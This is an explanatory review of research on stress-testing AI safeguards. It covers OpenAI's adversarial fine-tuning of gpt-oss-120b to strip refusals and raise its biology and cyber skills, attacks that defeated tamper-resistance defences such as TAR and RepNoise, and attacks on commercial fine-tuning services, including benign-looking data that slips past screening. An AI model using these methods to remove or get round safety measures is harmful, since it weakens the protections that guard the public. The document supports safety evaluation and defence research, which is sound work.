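OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the ability to build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the original training run at 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 GPUs. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would cost about $4 million, so the attacker must be limited more by expertise and data than by money. OpenAI used its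 own best training methods for the simulation, and few real attackers could match those.

**Removing refusals.** The team gave the model an extra stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The team ran every test on this version and on the versions with further training, so readers can see how much each stage contributed.

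**Training for biology.** Next, the researchers trained the model to answer specialist biology questions with a web browser. They added practice at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols because the model had trailed human experts most on that task in early experiments. They then compared its scores with those of experts, a helpful-only version of OpenAI's closed model o3, and three competing open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

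| Test | Expert baseline | Tuned model against experts | Against o3 | Against open rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on biological threats | about 20% | Above | Below | Level with all three, within noise |
| Tacit knowledge (multiple choice) | 80% | Below | One point above | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (faults in published protocols) | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek |
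| TroubleshootingBench (faults in unpublished protocols) | 36.4% | Below | Below | Clearly above |

The long-form test shows especially clearly that refusing to answer is different from being unable to. The released model scored zero because it refused every question, while the tuned model beat the expert baseline. The other three tests use harmless questions to measure skills that someone making a weapon would need, so the released model rarely refused them. Removing refusals could therefore do little to raise the model's scores on these tests, and on ProtocolQA it still scored below the experts after the extra practice.

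The tuned model's one-point lead over o3 on tacit knowledge is weak evidence. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b. When OpenAI tested the release version for the model card, o3 scored higher on every biology test, including the one for tacit knowledge.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, also ran four of its own tests. On average the tuned model did about as well as o3, and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. In a wider assessment that included long design tasks and manual red-teaming, SecureBio rated the tuned model below o3 in overall reliability and depth.

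**Training for cybersecurity.** The team trained the cyber version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program or system to retrieve a hidden string. On harder challenges written for professionals, it improved slightly, by less than the margin of error, and stayed below o3, by three percentage points according to the model card.

The evaluation also included five simulated networks, where a model has to chain several steps into a complete attack. Every model scored zero unaided. According to the paper, the models had some success when given hints, but OpenAI wrote in the model card that no model solved any scenario even with hints.

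Wallace and colleagues report that the extra training achieved little partly because the original model never refused on these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. A browser had helped in biology, but the cyber model didn't try to use one in 74% of cases, and browsing found something useful in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as wasting time on slow commands and giving up too soon. The team also trained the model further on successful solutions and had it choose between several possible next steps, but nothing they tried added more than four points.

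They also estimated that the model would need about 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones at least once. Someone searching public code for weaknesses on their own computer could make that many attempts, but on a live system, so many failures would probably attract attention.

OpenAI's framework sets a "High" threshold for each kind of risk. A model reaches it in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the tuned model did not reach High in either area. Wallace and colleagues say their findings contributed to the decision to release the weights.

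### What the outside reviewers asked for

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to comment on the method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models for dangerous capabilities. They made 22 recommendations. By OpenAI's count, it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked as urgent.

Some of the changes made the test harder for OpenAI to pass. The team added training data on faulty protocols and created TroubleshootingBench because the existing protocol test used published procedures that a model might have seen in training. They also updated an old virology test, tried stronger supporting software for the cyber tasks, and separated failures caused by refusal from those caused by inability.

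OpenAI listed three urgent recommendations that it had declined:

- A reviewer wanted the method of generating several attempts and keeping the best one applied to every test. OpenAI had tried this on part of the tests and expected little more from the rest.
- Another recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the threshold decision because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because none of its other tests gave the same signal.
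- The remaining one was to work out how well someone could do by using closed models and turning to an open model whenever those refused. OpenAI replied that closed models hardly refuse the harmless stand-in questions, so the calculation would reveal little.

OpenAI's answer to the last of these is fair, given the available tests. But the recommendation describes a plausible way to misuse an open model, and harmless stand-in questions can't show how much that method would help.

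In its own account of the review, METR (2025) reported that it had made 17 of the recommendations and considered six of them urgent. It judged that OpenAI had carried out five of these and partly addressed the other, which asked for clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI had first answered that it decides through a "holistic process", and later that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it didn't share the thresholds or the reasoning behind them.

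For the review, OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and it didn't ask METR to judge whether releasing the weights was a good idea. The results METR saw beforehand came from o4-mini, a different OpenAI model that the team had put through the same kind of training. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed its account before publication. METR says it removed one reference to a confidential draft at OpenAI's request but didn't change its conclusions.

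*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* later appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. Academic reviewers can assess a method, but they can't assess thresholds that OpenAI hasn't published any better than METR can.

### The marginal-risk argument

OpenAI based its case for release on both absolute and marginal risk. Even the tuned model was below High in absolute risk. Marginal risk is the danger that a release adds to what people can already do with existing models. Wallace and colleagues gave it more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases, because a developer can do little once the weights are public.

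Let *M* be the most harm that an attacker could do with the new model, and *B* the most they could do with models already available. If *M* is no greater than *B*, withholding the new model protects nobody and denies it to everyone with a good use for it. This is a reasonable way to think about a single release, but *M* and *B* are hard to estimate.

**The rival models had no equivalent training.** Wallace and colleagues estimated *M* by tuning gpt-oss-120b as hard as they could. For *B*, they ran the rival open models as released, using jailbreak prompts where those models refused, because they lacked the capacity to retrain them all. They admit that this underestimates the rivals, but it makes their conclusion safer, since tuning the rivals would probably have narrowed the gap with gpt-oss-120b.

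Their estimate of *M* may also be too low, which would be an error in the opposite direction. They list a small training set, simple tools and the lack of further pretraining, which could have added knowledge, as possible reasons. OpenAI had reduced the amount of biology in the pretraining text of gpt-oss-120b but not in that of o4-mini, and after similar training to remove refusals the two did about equally well on biology. This partial check suggests that putting the missing text back might not help an attacker much.

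The comparison with rivals also looks better for OpenAI overall than on individual tests. OpenAI says that on most biology tests at least one existing open model came close to the tuned gpt-oss-120b, but it wasn't always the same model. An attacker could switch between several models, though that takes more work than using one. On TroubleshootingBench, gpt-oss-120b clearly beat all the rivals, even before the extra training. This is the only one of the four tests built on protocols that aren't available online, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the answers. The test is also small, with 52 questions in the expert comparison, so each question is worth almost two percentage points.

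Attackers may also choose a model for reasons other than test scores. Wallace and colleagues mention how easy a model is to fine-tune and run, and how often it makes things up. gpt-oss-120b fits on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, which could make it more attractive than a larger model with similar scores.

**OpenAI set the thresholds itself.** The claim that the tuned gpt-oss-120b was below High also relies on a comparison with o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, and the tuned model did worse than o3 on most tests. Anyone who doubts the judgement about o3 therefore has reason to doubt the one about gpt-oss-120b. METR noted that o3 had beaten the expert baselines in three of OpenAI's four biology evaluations at the time, all except ProtocolQA. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, so it had placed the threshold somewhere between o3 and ChatGPT Agent.

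The baselines are also a little unclear. For ProtocolQA, Wallace and colleagues describe 54% as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, while the model card lists it as a consensus score and puts the median expert at 42%. The tuned model scored below both, so the conclusion holds here, but with a stronger model it could depend on which baseline is used.

**Baselines go out of date.** Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was still testing, too late for SecureBio's assessment. SecureBio could compare gpt-oss-120b only with DeepSeek R1-0528, and gpt-oss-120b generally did better. OpenAI then compared it with the newer models and concluded that they had caught up. The apparent marginal risk of the same model therefore changed because the comparisons were made a few weeks apart.

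The same argument can justify a long series of small steps. If five developers in turn each release a model that scores four points above the best open one, none of them advances the frontier by much, but together they move it by 20 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say that developers should also consider absolute risk, so that successive releases don't gradually bring open models to High or beyond. The absolute threshold is therefore the more important half of the argument, but it's also the harder half for outsiders to check.

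### Worst-case tests since gpt-oss

OpenAI's test was unusual for its time. Dombrowski and colleagues reviewed what other open-weight developers had published by mid-2025 and found that Meta generally gave no figures for dangerous capabilities, Alibaba had published a brief test of refusals for Qwen2.5, and DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluations. As far as they could tell, neither Meta nor Alibaba had tried to remove the safeguards before testing.

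Meta's later preparedness report for Code World Model, an open-weight model for programming, had the same gap. Meta assumed that a malicious user wouldn't be an expert in developing language models, so it left malicious fine-tuning out of the assessment. It relied mainly on showing that the model was weaker than other open models, which is the marginal-risk argument without the worst-case test. The assumption about users is hard to defend when one person can remove the refusals cheaply and share the modified model.

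Meta released another open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, in August 2026. Its model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, covers chemical and biological, cyber, and loss-of-control risks. A low rating for any of these would be much stronger evidence if Meta had tested a version it had tried to make dangerous, rather than the version people download.

Some of the 2026 evidence on unrestricted models comes from outside the companies that made the models. The April evaluation of Kimi K2.5 included a fine-tuning experiment, though on a tiny fraction of the budget OpenAI assumed. *Fool's Gold* tested competence directly by checking the models' harmful answers for true content, but didn't train the models in new skills.

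Government institutes have also tested newer open models without retraining them. CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI models, assessed Kimi K3 with the UK's AI Security Institute in 2026, shortly before Moonshot published the weights. CAISI switched off the safeguards on the American closed models it compared with K3, so that refusals wouldn't hide what those models could do. According to TechInformed, a trade outlet, K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or carry out offensive operations. The released version of K3 was already close to unrestricted for this kind of work.

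The results suggest that a baseline for open models can go out of date quickly. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working attack, TechInformed reports that K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2, an earlier open model, scored 24%. K3 didn't achieve full control in any of 41 tasks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the strongest comparison models did so in 20 on average. Forkast reports that K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, while the American models reached step 28.5. But K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

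A year earlier, no model in OpenAI's study had completed any of its five simulated networks unaided. The networks differ, so the two results don't measure progress precisely, but a developer that compared its next open model with K3 would have a far more capable baseline than OpenAI did. CAISI describes its findings as preliminary and based on a small set of benchmarks. The findings also set only a lower limit on what K3 can do, since someone could train it further for hacking, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b.

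*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends that developers treat testing under adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary step before publishing weights, because ordinary tests give only a lower bound on the worst case. It also recommends considering the many versions that others might make, including by merging a model with another, compressing it or training a smaller model on its outputs. OpenAI's test covered fine-tuning and better supporting software, and took the resources of a leading laboratory. Smaller developers would probably need a cheaper version, or an outside institute to run the test for them.

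## Tests of defences built into the weights

A worst-case test measures how dangerous a model could become if someone retrained it. A developer who finds the result unacceptable but still wants to publish the weights needs a way to make the retraining fail. Filters and monitoring can't do this once the weights are public, so the protection has to be built into the weights and survive attempts to change them. Researchers call this property tamper resistance.

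Some defences aim to keep a model refusing harmful requests after further training, which is hard because ordinary safety training mostly changes the first few words of an answer. Others aim to remove hazardous knowledge and make it difficult to restore, so that the model could give little dangerous information even if it stopped refusing.

### TAR and its simulated attacker

Outside researchers have examined one defence, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), especially closely. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, assume an attacker who has the weights and can fine-tune them for about 1,000 to 5,000 steps. They also assume the attacker won't use a large fraction of the computing needed to pretrain the model, since someone with that much could train their own unprotected model. A safeguard counts as tamper-resistant if the model still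 does well on safety tests after many different strong attacks. A developer could meet that standard by overwriting the weights with random noise, so the model must also keep its ordinary abilities.

TAR has two stages. In the first, the researchers give the model an ordinary safeguard, which needn't resist tampering. To restrict hazardous knowledge, they train the model so that its activations on hazardous text move towards random values while its performance on other text stays much the same.

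The second stage puts an attacker inside the training loop. Each round goes like this:

1. Take the current model and fine-tune a copy of it for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how far the attack worked, using a "tamper-resistance loss" that is low when the attack has failed.
3. Adjust the original model in the direction that would have made the attack fail, while penalising any loss of ordinary ability.

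In symbols, the training looks for weights θ that solve

minimise over θ:  λ₁ · E[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ₂ · E[ L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h₀(x)‖² ]

Here attack(θ) is the model's weights after a simulated attack, and E means an average. The first term is the tamper-resistance loss averaged over the simulated attacks. The second term preserves ordinary ability, using harmless text *x*. L_LM is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly, and the squared distance compares the model's activations h_θ(x) with those at the end of the first stage, h₀(x). The two λs set the balance between the terms.

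Finding the best change to θ exactly would require working out how that change affects each of the attacker's 64 steps. TAR instead treats the attacker's total change to the weights as a fixed amount δ, so the attacked weights are θ + δ, and applies any adjustment that would improve the attacked model directly to θ. This ignores how the attacker's steps would differ if the starting model were different.

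The choice of tamper-resistance loss turned out to matter a lot. Earlier work had maximised the attacker's own training loss, which means making the attacked model give the correct next token a low probability. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the attacker's loss shot up for the first few steps and then quickly came down again. They did better by maximising entropy,

H = −Σᵥ p(v) log p(v)

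where p(v) is the probability that the attacked model gives to token *v*. Entropy is highest when every possible next token is equally likely, so the aim is an attacked model that can only guess how a hazardous text continues. With this loss, the training eventually held the attacker back for all 64 steps. To protect refusals, they used the loss from direct preference optimisation instead.

### The robustness first claimed

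Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and attacked the resulting model in 28 ways, varying the training text, learning rate, batch size and optimizer. Most attacks ran for 1,000 steps and some for 5,000. They tested hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions. Guessing scores 25%, so a successful defence would keep the score near that level after the attacks. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the "after" figures averaged over all 28 attacks. General knowledge is measured by accuracy on MMLU subjects unrelated to the hazardous one.

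| Hazardous subject | No defence | Best rival, after attacks | TAR, before attacks | TAR, after attacks | General knowledge, no defence and TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 57.2 | 24.0 | 31.3 | 67.3 and 54.9 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 42.3 | 29.2 | 27.6 | 68.2 and 57.9 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 39.4 | 26.3 | 29.5 | 68.2 and 55.8 |

The clearest result is in biology. The attacks restored most of the knowledge that three of the four rival defences had suppressed, and the fourth rival had left the model scoring 50.4% even before the attacks. With TAR, the model's score rose by only about 7 points and stayed close to guessing. In one attack, the attacker's loss stayed above 7 for all 1,000 steps, so the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of less than 0.1%. Against a model with a rival defence, the same attack reduced the loss to a dangerous level in under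 20 steps.

The defence also lowered the model's general knowledge scores by 10 to 12 points, a relative loss of 15% to 18%, which Tamirisa and colleagues call a modest trade-off. TAR's loss is above the limit that Hossain and colleagues set for attacks, which they don't count as successful if the model loses more than a tenth of its score on a similar test.

The strong claims for TAR concern hazardous knowledge. The version that protects refusals helped only slightly, even in the original tests. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded against it 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model. Its conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3.

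Two of the 28 attacks used LoRA, and TAR failed against both. Tamirisa and colleagues report this and expect that later work could easily fix it, but they still claim in their abstract that attackers can't remove the safeguards even after thousands of fine-tuning steps. This is a large exception, because most people with modest hardware use LoRA.

### Re-running the same attacks

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), some of whom ran the 2023 fine-tuning experiments, retested TAR in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They also tested RepNoise, a 2024 defence by Rosati and others that pushes a model's activations on harmful questions and answers towards random noise. Rosati's team had reported that a defended Llama 2 still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

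Qi and colleagues tested both defences using the defended weights the original teams had released, and tried only the kinds of attack those teams claimed their defences could resist. They left out TAR's refusal version because its reported benefit was marginal.

An attack's result can vary from run to run. The original RepNoise code fed in the training examples in the same order every time, so each attack always gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the order, changed nothing else, and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful run left the defended model about as harmful as an undefended one. They also repeated three attacks on TAR that had originally failed or had recovered only about 45% accuracy on the biology questions. Each attack's best of five runs exceeded 60%.

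The original figures were within the range of the new ones, so nobody had misreported them. But each came from a single run, and results varied widely between runs. A single run is a poor guide to what an attacker can do, because an attacker can repeat a failed run and keep the best result.

**Training code and settings.** Replacing each team's own training program with a widely used standard one made the attacks more reliable, and a model defended with RepNoise was then no better protected than an undefended one. Small changes to the training schedule had a similar effect on TAR. Qi and colleagues found that the attacker's loss jumped in the first few steps of some attacks because the weight updates were extremely large. They suspect that TAR works partly by destabilising the start of training, and in their tests a steadier start was enough to recover most of the restricted knowledge. If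 they are right, TAR kept some of the weakness that Tamirisa and colleagues tried to avoid by choosing the entropy loss.

The usual WMDP test checks only which answer letter a model assigns the highest probability as its first token. The first public version of TAR scored about 25% on it, about what guessing would give. Qi and colleagues put the same questions to the model in Llama 3's normal chat format, let it answer in free text, and had GPT-4o or people pick out the answer. It then scored above 45% without any further training, so it had kept much more of its knowledge than the usual test suggested.

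A second version of TAR no longer had this problem, but it had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions. Qi and colleagues also found that its abilities had dropped on a wider range of tasks than the original tests covered. TAR also made the model answer some harmful requests that ordinary Llama 3 refused.

An average over attacks can hide a defence's failure. Many of the 28 attacks were similar. In the biology tests, 20 of them fine-tuned on the same dataset with different settings, and only two used LoRA. If 26 attacks left a model at 25% and the two LoRA attacks restored it to 70%, the average would be about 28%. That would look like a successful defence, although anyone who used LoRA would defeat it. Qi and colleagues argue that the worst case matters more for security, and they are surely right where the weights are public, since the attacker picks the method.

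They also checked whether the defences had removed information from the models, reasoning that training on unrelated data shouldn't restore information a model has really lost. Yet fine-tuning the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples largely restored its harmful answers. Fine-tuning TAR on the text its designers had wanted it to remember restored much of its accuracy on the hazardous questions. The TAR result is slightly weaker evidence, because that text was also about biology and might have helped a little with the test. Still, both results fit the wrapper account, in which later training changes how a model uses its abilities and mostly leaves the abilities in place.

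Qi and colleagues tested only two defences, with five runs per attack, and accept that both may still make attacks harder in some cases. But the pattern seems general. According to Casper and colleagues, papers that propose defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but when other researchers attack them, even the best defences last only several hundred training steps, and many fail within dozens. Models with longer-lasting defences tend to lose much of their general knowledge and fluency.

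The comparison mixes examples and steps. At 64 examples per step, 300 steps use 19,200 examples, so some claims may be less inflated than they look. This caveat doesn't apply to TAR, whose designers stated their claim in steps.

### A search over many attacks

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench partly because these contradictory results were hard to compare. They tested 21 models against nine kinds of tampering. For each pairing, an automatic search tried 40 combinations of settings, or roughly 7,500 trials in all. From each search, they kept the most harmful result that stayed within their limit on how much ability the model could lose.

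All the models, including five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had worst-case StrongREJECT scores above 0.74. The defences' designers had published these five models themselves, so faulty reimplementation can't explain the result. Undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 0.88, and the version with CRL, a defence that tries to separate harmful from harmless activations, reached 0.87. TAR lowered the worst-case score the most, by 0.12, but it scored only 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, against about 0.45 for the undefended model. About 0.08 of that loss came from not giving answers in the requested format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

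Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models, using the settings from the original papers. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, four of the defences left the average harm score after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended model's. Two others reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09, about what guessing would give, and the attacked models still averaged at least 0.70 for harm. TAR lowered the average harm score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and did not lower it on the other two.

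The defences did better against a much weaker attack, in which training lasted at most 64 steps and only 2% of the data was harmful. When tuned for this attack, a defence called Booster cut the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. Against the full-strength attack, neither of the two tuned defences got the score below 0.82 at any setting tested.

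The weaker attack is a fair model of some fine-tuning APIs, where the provider decides how long training lasts and may remove much of the harmful data. Some of these defences might therefore be worth using in those APIs, though an attacker with open weights can train for more than 64 steps. Some might also help people who fine-tune on harmless data and want the model to keep refusing harmful requests. CRL, for example, lowered the average harm score after benign fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26.

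TamperBench is mostly limited to models with up to 8 billion weights, although smaller searches on two undefended larger models, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, reached 0.86 and 0.93. Its main results rely on a single harm score. An attacker who ran more than the benchmark's forty trials might do better than the published worst cases. Hossain and colleagues tested only defences that protect refusal, not those that aim to keep the model ignorant.

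Attackers may not need to retrain a model to get past its safeguards. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that models with safeguards meant to resist harmful fine-tuning also gave many more harmful answers under tampering that took fewer resources and involved no training.

Some newly proposed defences rest on thin evidence. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, tested Booster on Llama-2-7B, alone and combined with another method. Booster alone had the highest refusal rate after the attack, at 50%, while the combination produced the least content flagged by a moderation filter. But they used ten prompts and one run per setting, so 50% means five refusals, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. They say they have observed a pattern and haven't established an effect, a caveat missing from many earlier papers.

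### Leaving the knowledge out

If later training mostly leaves knowledge in place, it may be easier to keep that knowledge out of the model from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing text on dual-use biology (research that could be used for either medicine or weapons) from a model's pretraining data.

The data filtering had up to two stages. First, a language model extracted key terms from 24,453 specialist documents, and all the pretraining text was searched for them. More than 91% of pretraining documents passed this check, which took little computing. In the two-stage version, a small classifier then read each document that contained two or more of the terms and decided whether to drop it, using less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. A stricter version skipped the classifier and dropped every document that the term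 search caught, about 8% of the pretraining text.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens of text. The models trained on filtered text scored low on the biology part of WMDP and did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tests. They also resisted fine-tuning on biothreat-related text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the same model lasted with defences added after pretraining.

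O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of the comparison because it takes a lot of compute and is delicate to run, and because in earlier tests it had resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's other abilities. They instead used circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on harmful text, alone and combined with a form of adversarial training. This was a reasonable choice, since circuit breaking had performed best in an earlier benchmark.

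This is the strongest evidence of tamper resistance so far, but what it covers is narrow.

A filtered model can still answer questions using hazardous information from a scientific paper that the user supplies or a search tool that the user connects. Circuit breaking helped against this and worked well alongside filtering, but no defence that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents.

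Filtering also works only where the harm depends on specialised knowledge. Casper and colleagues conclude in a review of several studies that removing a whole scientific field from the training data makes a model durably ignorant of it, but removing toxic text or examples of compliance doesn't durably prevent the behaviour. Writing harassment takes no rare knowledge, so there is no specialised field to remove. Hacking is difficult to filter because the skills needed to attack a system are closely tied to those needed to defend it. Casper and O'Brien led both the filtering study and this review, so the review's favourable view of filtering is partly an assessment of their own work.

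It is also unclear how well the result carries over to the models people worry about. The models tested were small and had no chat training, and the unfiltered one got only about 50% on the biology questions, so it had limited knowledge to lose. Larger models learn more from each document and might need much stricter filtering. OpenAI reduced the amount of biology in the pretraining text of gpt-oss-120b with little apparent effect, but developers seldom publish how much they removed, so it is hard to tell why one attempt worked and another didn't. Developers also can't add this protection to a finished model, and they may discover that the filter was too weak only after an expensive training run.

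### What a bounded claim covers

Qi and colleagues want researchers to name the attacks that a defence should withstand and then try hard to break it within those limits. They compare this to how safes are rated. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, but it doesn't cover other tools or longer attacks.

For a model, the equivalent would be "this safeguard resisted N steps of these attacks". A reader can learn something from that. People who fine-tuned in one of those ways, for no longer than that, failed to undo the safeguard. This is useful to a provider that controls how its customers train, and it gives other researchers a specific claim to check. For open weights, it leaves out a good deal:

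- **Other methods.** TAR resisted thousands of steps of full fine-tuning and failed against LoRA. The number of steps in one kind of attack may say nothing about another.
- **Repeated attempts.** One failed run doesn't rule out success on the next. A claim based on the worst of many runs is worth much more than one based on a single run or an average.
- **Cost.** A step has no fixed price or size, since it depends on the model and the batch. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the cost of *Deep Ignorance*'s 10,000 steps at about $200, or two cents a step. Casper and colleagues similarly think that thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, and they aren't sure that finding suitable training data is much of an obstacle.
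- **Size.** If a model a hundred times larger cost a hundred times as much per step, the same attack would cost $20,000. But it might need more steps or fewer, and the forum post's author knew of no rigorous study of this.
- **What happened on the way.** A safeguard that gives way gradually and one that collapses at the last step can look the same in a before-and-after test. *TamperTest* (2026) is a framework that tracks safety and ability throughout fine-tuning and summarises the whole course in one number.

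The comparison with safes also makes the present tests look better than they are. Safes are rated on the assumption that an expert is trying to get in, but researchers have often tested a defence against a fixed list of attacks, some of them chosen while still designing it. Someone who removes the safeguards from an open-weight model can also work in private, fail as often as they like, and share the modified model with everyone else, whereas a burglar has to break into each safe separately and may be caught.

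## Tests of commercial fine-tuning services

Defences built into open weights tend to fail because the attacker chooses the training method and can keep trying in private. A company that sells fine-tuning through an API keeps the weights and runs the training itself. It can therefore screen the data, mix in examples of refusal, test the tuned model, filter its inputs and outputs, monitor how customers use it, and shut it down.

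Researchers have tested the first few of these measures much more than the later ones. Most of the published figures come from 2023 versions of OpenAI's service, which the company has since changed and is now closing.

### Screening the training data

Qi and colleagues ran the 100 harmful examples they had used to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo through three automatic moderation tools. OpenAI's public moderation endpoint flagged 17 of the instructions and 21 of the harmful answers, Perspective flagged 4 and 17, and Detoxify flagged 6 and 27. OpenAI's screening of fine-tuning data, which it ran on every job, flagged none of the examples. GPT-4, given a written policy and a scoring guide, gave all 100 the top harm score, so a much better screen for openly harmful data was already possible.

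A tool that catches only 17% of harmful instructions can still be useful, because a provider screens whole datasets. If the provider rejected every dataset with even one flagged instruction, it would reject a random ten of these examples about 85% of the time (1 − 0.83¹⁰), and it would certainly reject the full hundred. But this rule could also reject honest customers' datasets. If the tool wrongly flagged one ordinary example in a thousand, a dataset of 50,000 would contain about 50 false alarms. A provider therefore has to tolerate some flags, and Qi and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had set its screening to be much more conservative than its public tool. Staff couldn't realistically check every dataset by hand either, since OpenAI reported in April 2024 that thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models through its API.

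In March 2025 Microsoft, which sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, described a stricter policy. According to Microsoft, the service automatically evaluated the training data, stopped the job if it found harmful content above a set severity, and told the customer which kinds of harm it had found. It didn't charge for jobs that failed this way.

Dataset size is a weak warning sign of harmful fine-tuning. Google Cloud's customer guide *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500 examples for best results. The harmful datasets in the 2023 experiments on OpenAI's models ranged from ten examples to a few hundred, so by size many of them would have looked like ordinary small jobs.

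Better classifiers would still miss data that weakens refusals without containing anything harmful. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, propose judging each example by what training on it would do to the model. Let *g* be the gradient of the training loss on one example, η the learning rate, and *S* a score for how safely the model responds to harmful requests. Training on the example moves the weights by roughly −η*g*, so to a first approximation

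change in S ≈ −η (g · ∇S)

When the product g · ∇S is positive, training on the example makes the model less safe, even if the example looks harmless. Hu and colleagues use this product as the example's harmfulness score. The provider first trains on all the customer's data and tests the result. If the model fails, the provider scores every example, drops those with the highest scores, and trains again. It rejects the job if no version is both safe and useful. Scoring the whole dataset takes about as much computing as one pass of training.

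Hu and colleagues mixed three kinds of harmful data, in varying proportions, into four ordinary datasets. They report that attacks on the resulting models succeeded less than 6% of the time, a lower rate than with any other method they compared. The score is an approximation made with the original model, and its theoretical error grows with the number of training steps. More importantly, they assume that the provider's safety test is accurate and leave out attacks designed to fool it. The method therefore looks most useful for honest customers whose data happen to be damaging, since its protection against a determined attacker can be no better than the safety test.

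Any screening also requires the provider to inspect the customer's data, which Qi and colleagues list as a drawback because of privacy and intellectual property concerns. A hospital or law firm might reasonably object.

### Mixing in examples of refusal

A provider that can't detect the harmful examples in a training set can still add safety examples to it. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same 100 harmful examples mixed with varying numbers of safety examples, then repeated their test of 330 requests.

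| Safety examples added | Harmfulness rate | Average score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.8% | 4.82 |
| 10 | 72.1% | 4.03 |
| 50 | 26.4% | 2.11 |
| 100 | 23.0% | 2.00 |

When trained on equal numbers of harmful and safety examples, the model gave about 76 replies with the top harm score, compared with 303 when trained on the harmful examples alone and six before fine-tuning. Most of the reduction came from the first 50 safety examples, and doubling that number removed only about 11 more harmful replies. Qi and colleagues expected that the safety examples would not fully restore the model's original safety, since OpenAI had used RLHF to train it to refuse and they were adding only instruction tuning.

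The ten examples that contained nothing overtly harmful had passed every screen the researchers tried. In another test, adding ten safety examples to them cut the harmfulness rate from 87.3% to 13.0%. This is encouraging because the safety examples prevented much of the harm that screening had missed.

A provider wouldn't know how many harmful examples a customer had submitted, though, so it would have to choose the number of safety examples from the size of the dataset, and that number could be too small. When the same researchers trained the model on the ordinary Alpaca data with a thousand safety examples added, it still gave four times as many harmful replies as the original model. They also didn't measure how the added refusals affected the model's usefulness, which would matter to customers.

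OpenAI's later service may have done better with ordinary data, because Fraser and colleagues' fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o-mini complied with fewer harmful requests than the original model. OpenAI doesn't publish enough for outsiders to tell which safety measures helped.

### GPT-4 in 2023

Soon after the GPT-3.5 Turbo results, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) tested whether a stronger model would better resist harmful fine-tuning. In *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, they trained GPT-4 on 340 harmful examples. OpenAI wasn't yet selling GPT-4 fine-tuning to the public, but they had access through a red-teaming project with the company. They then tested the model on 59 requests that broke OpenAI's terms of service. The original GPT-4 answered 4 (6.8%), and the fine-tuned version answered 56 (94.9%).

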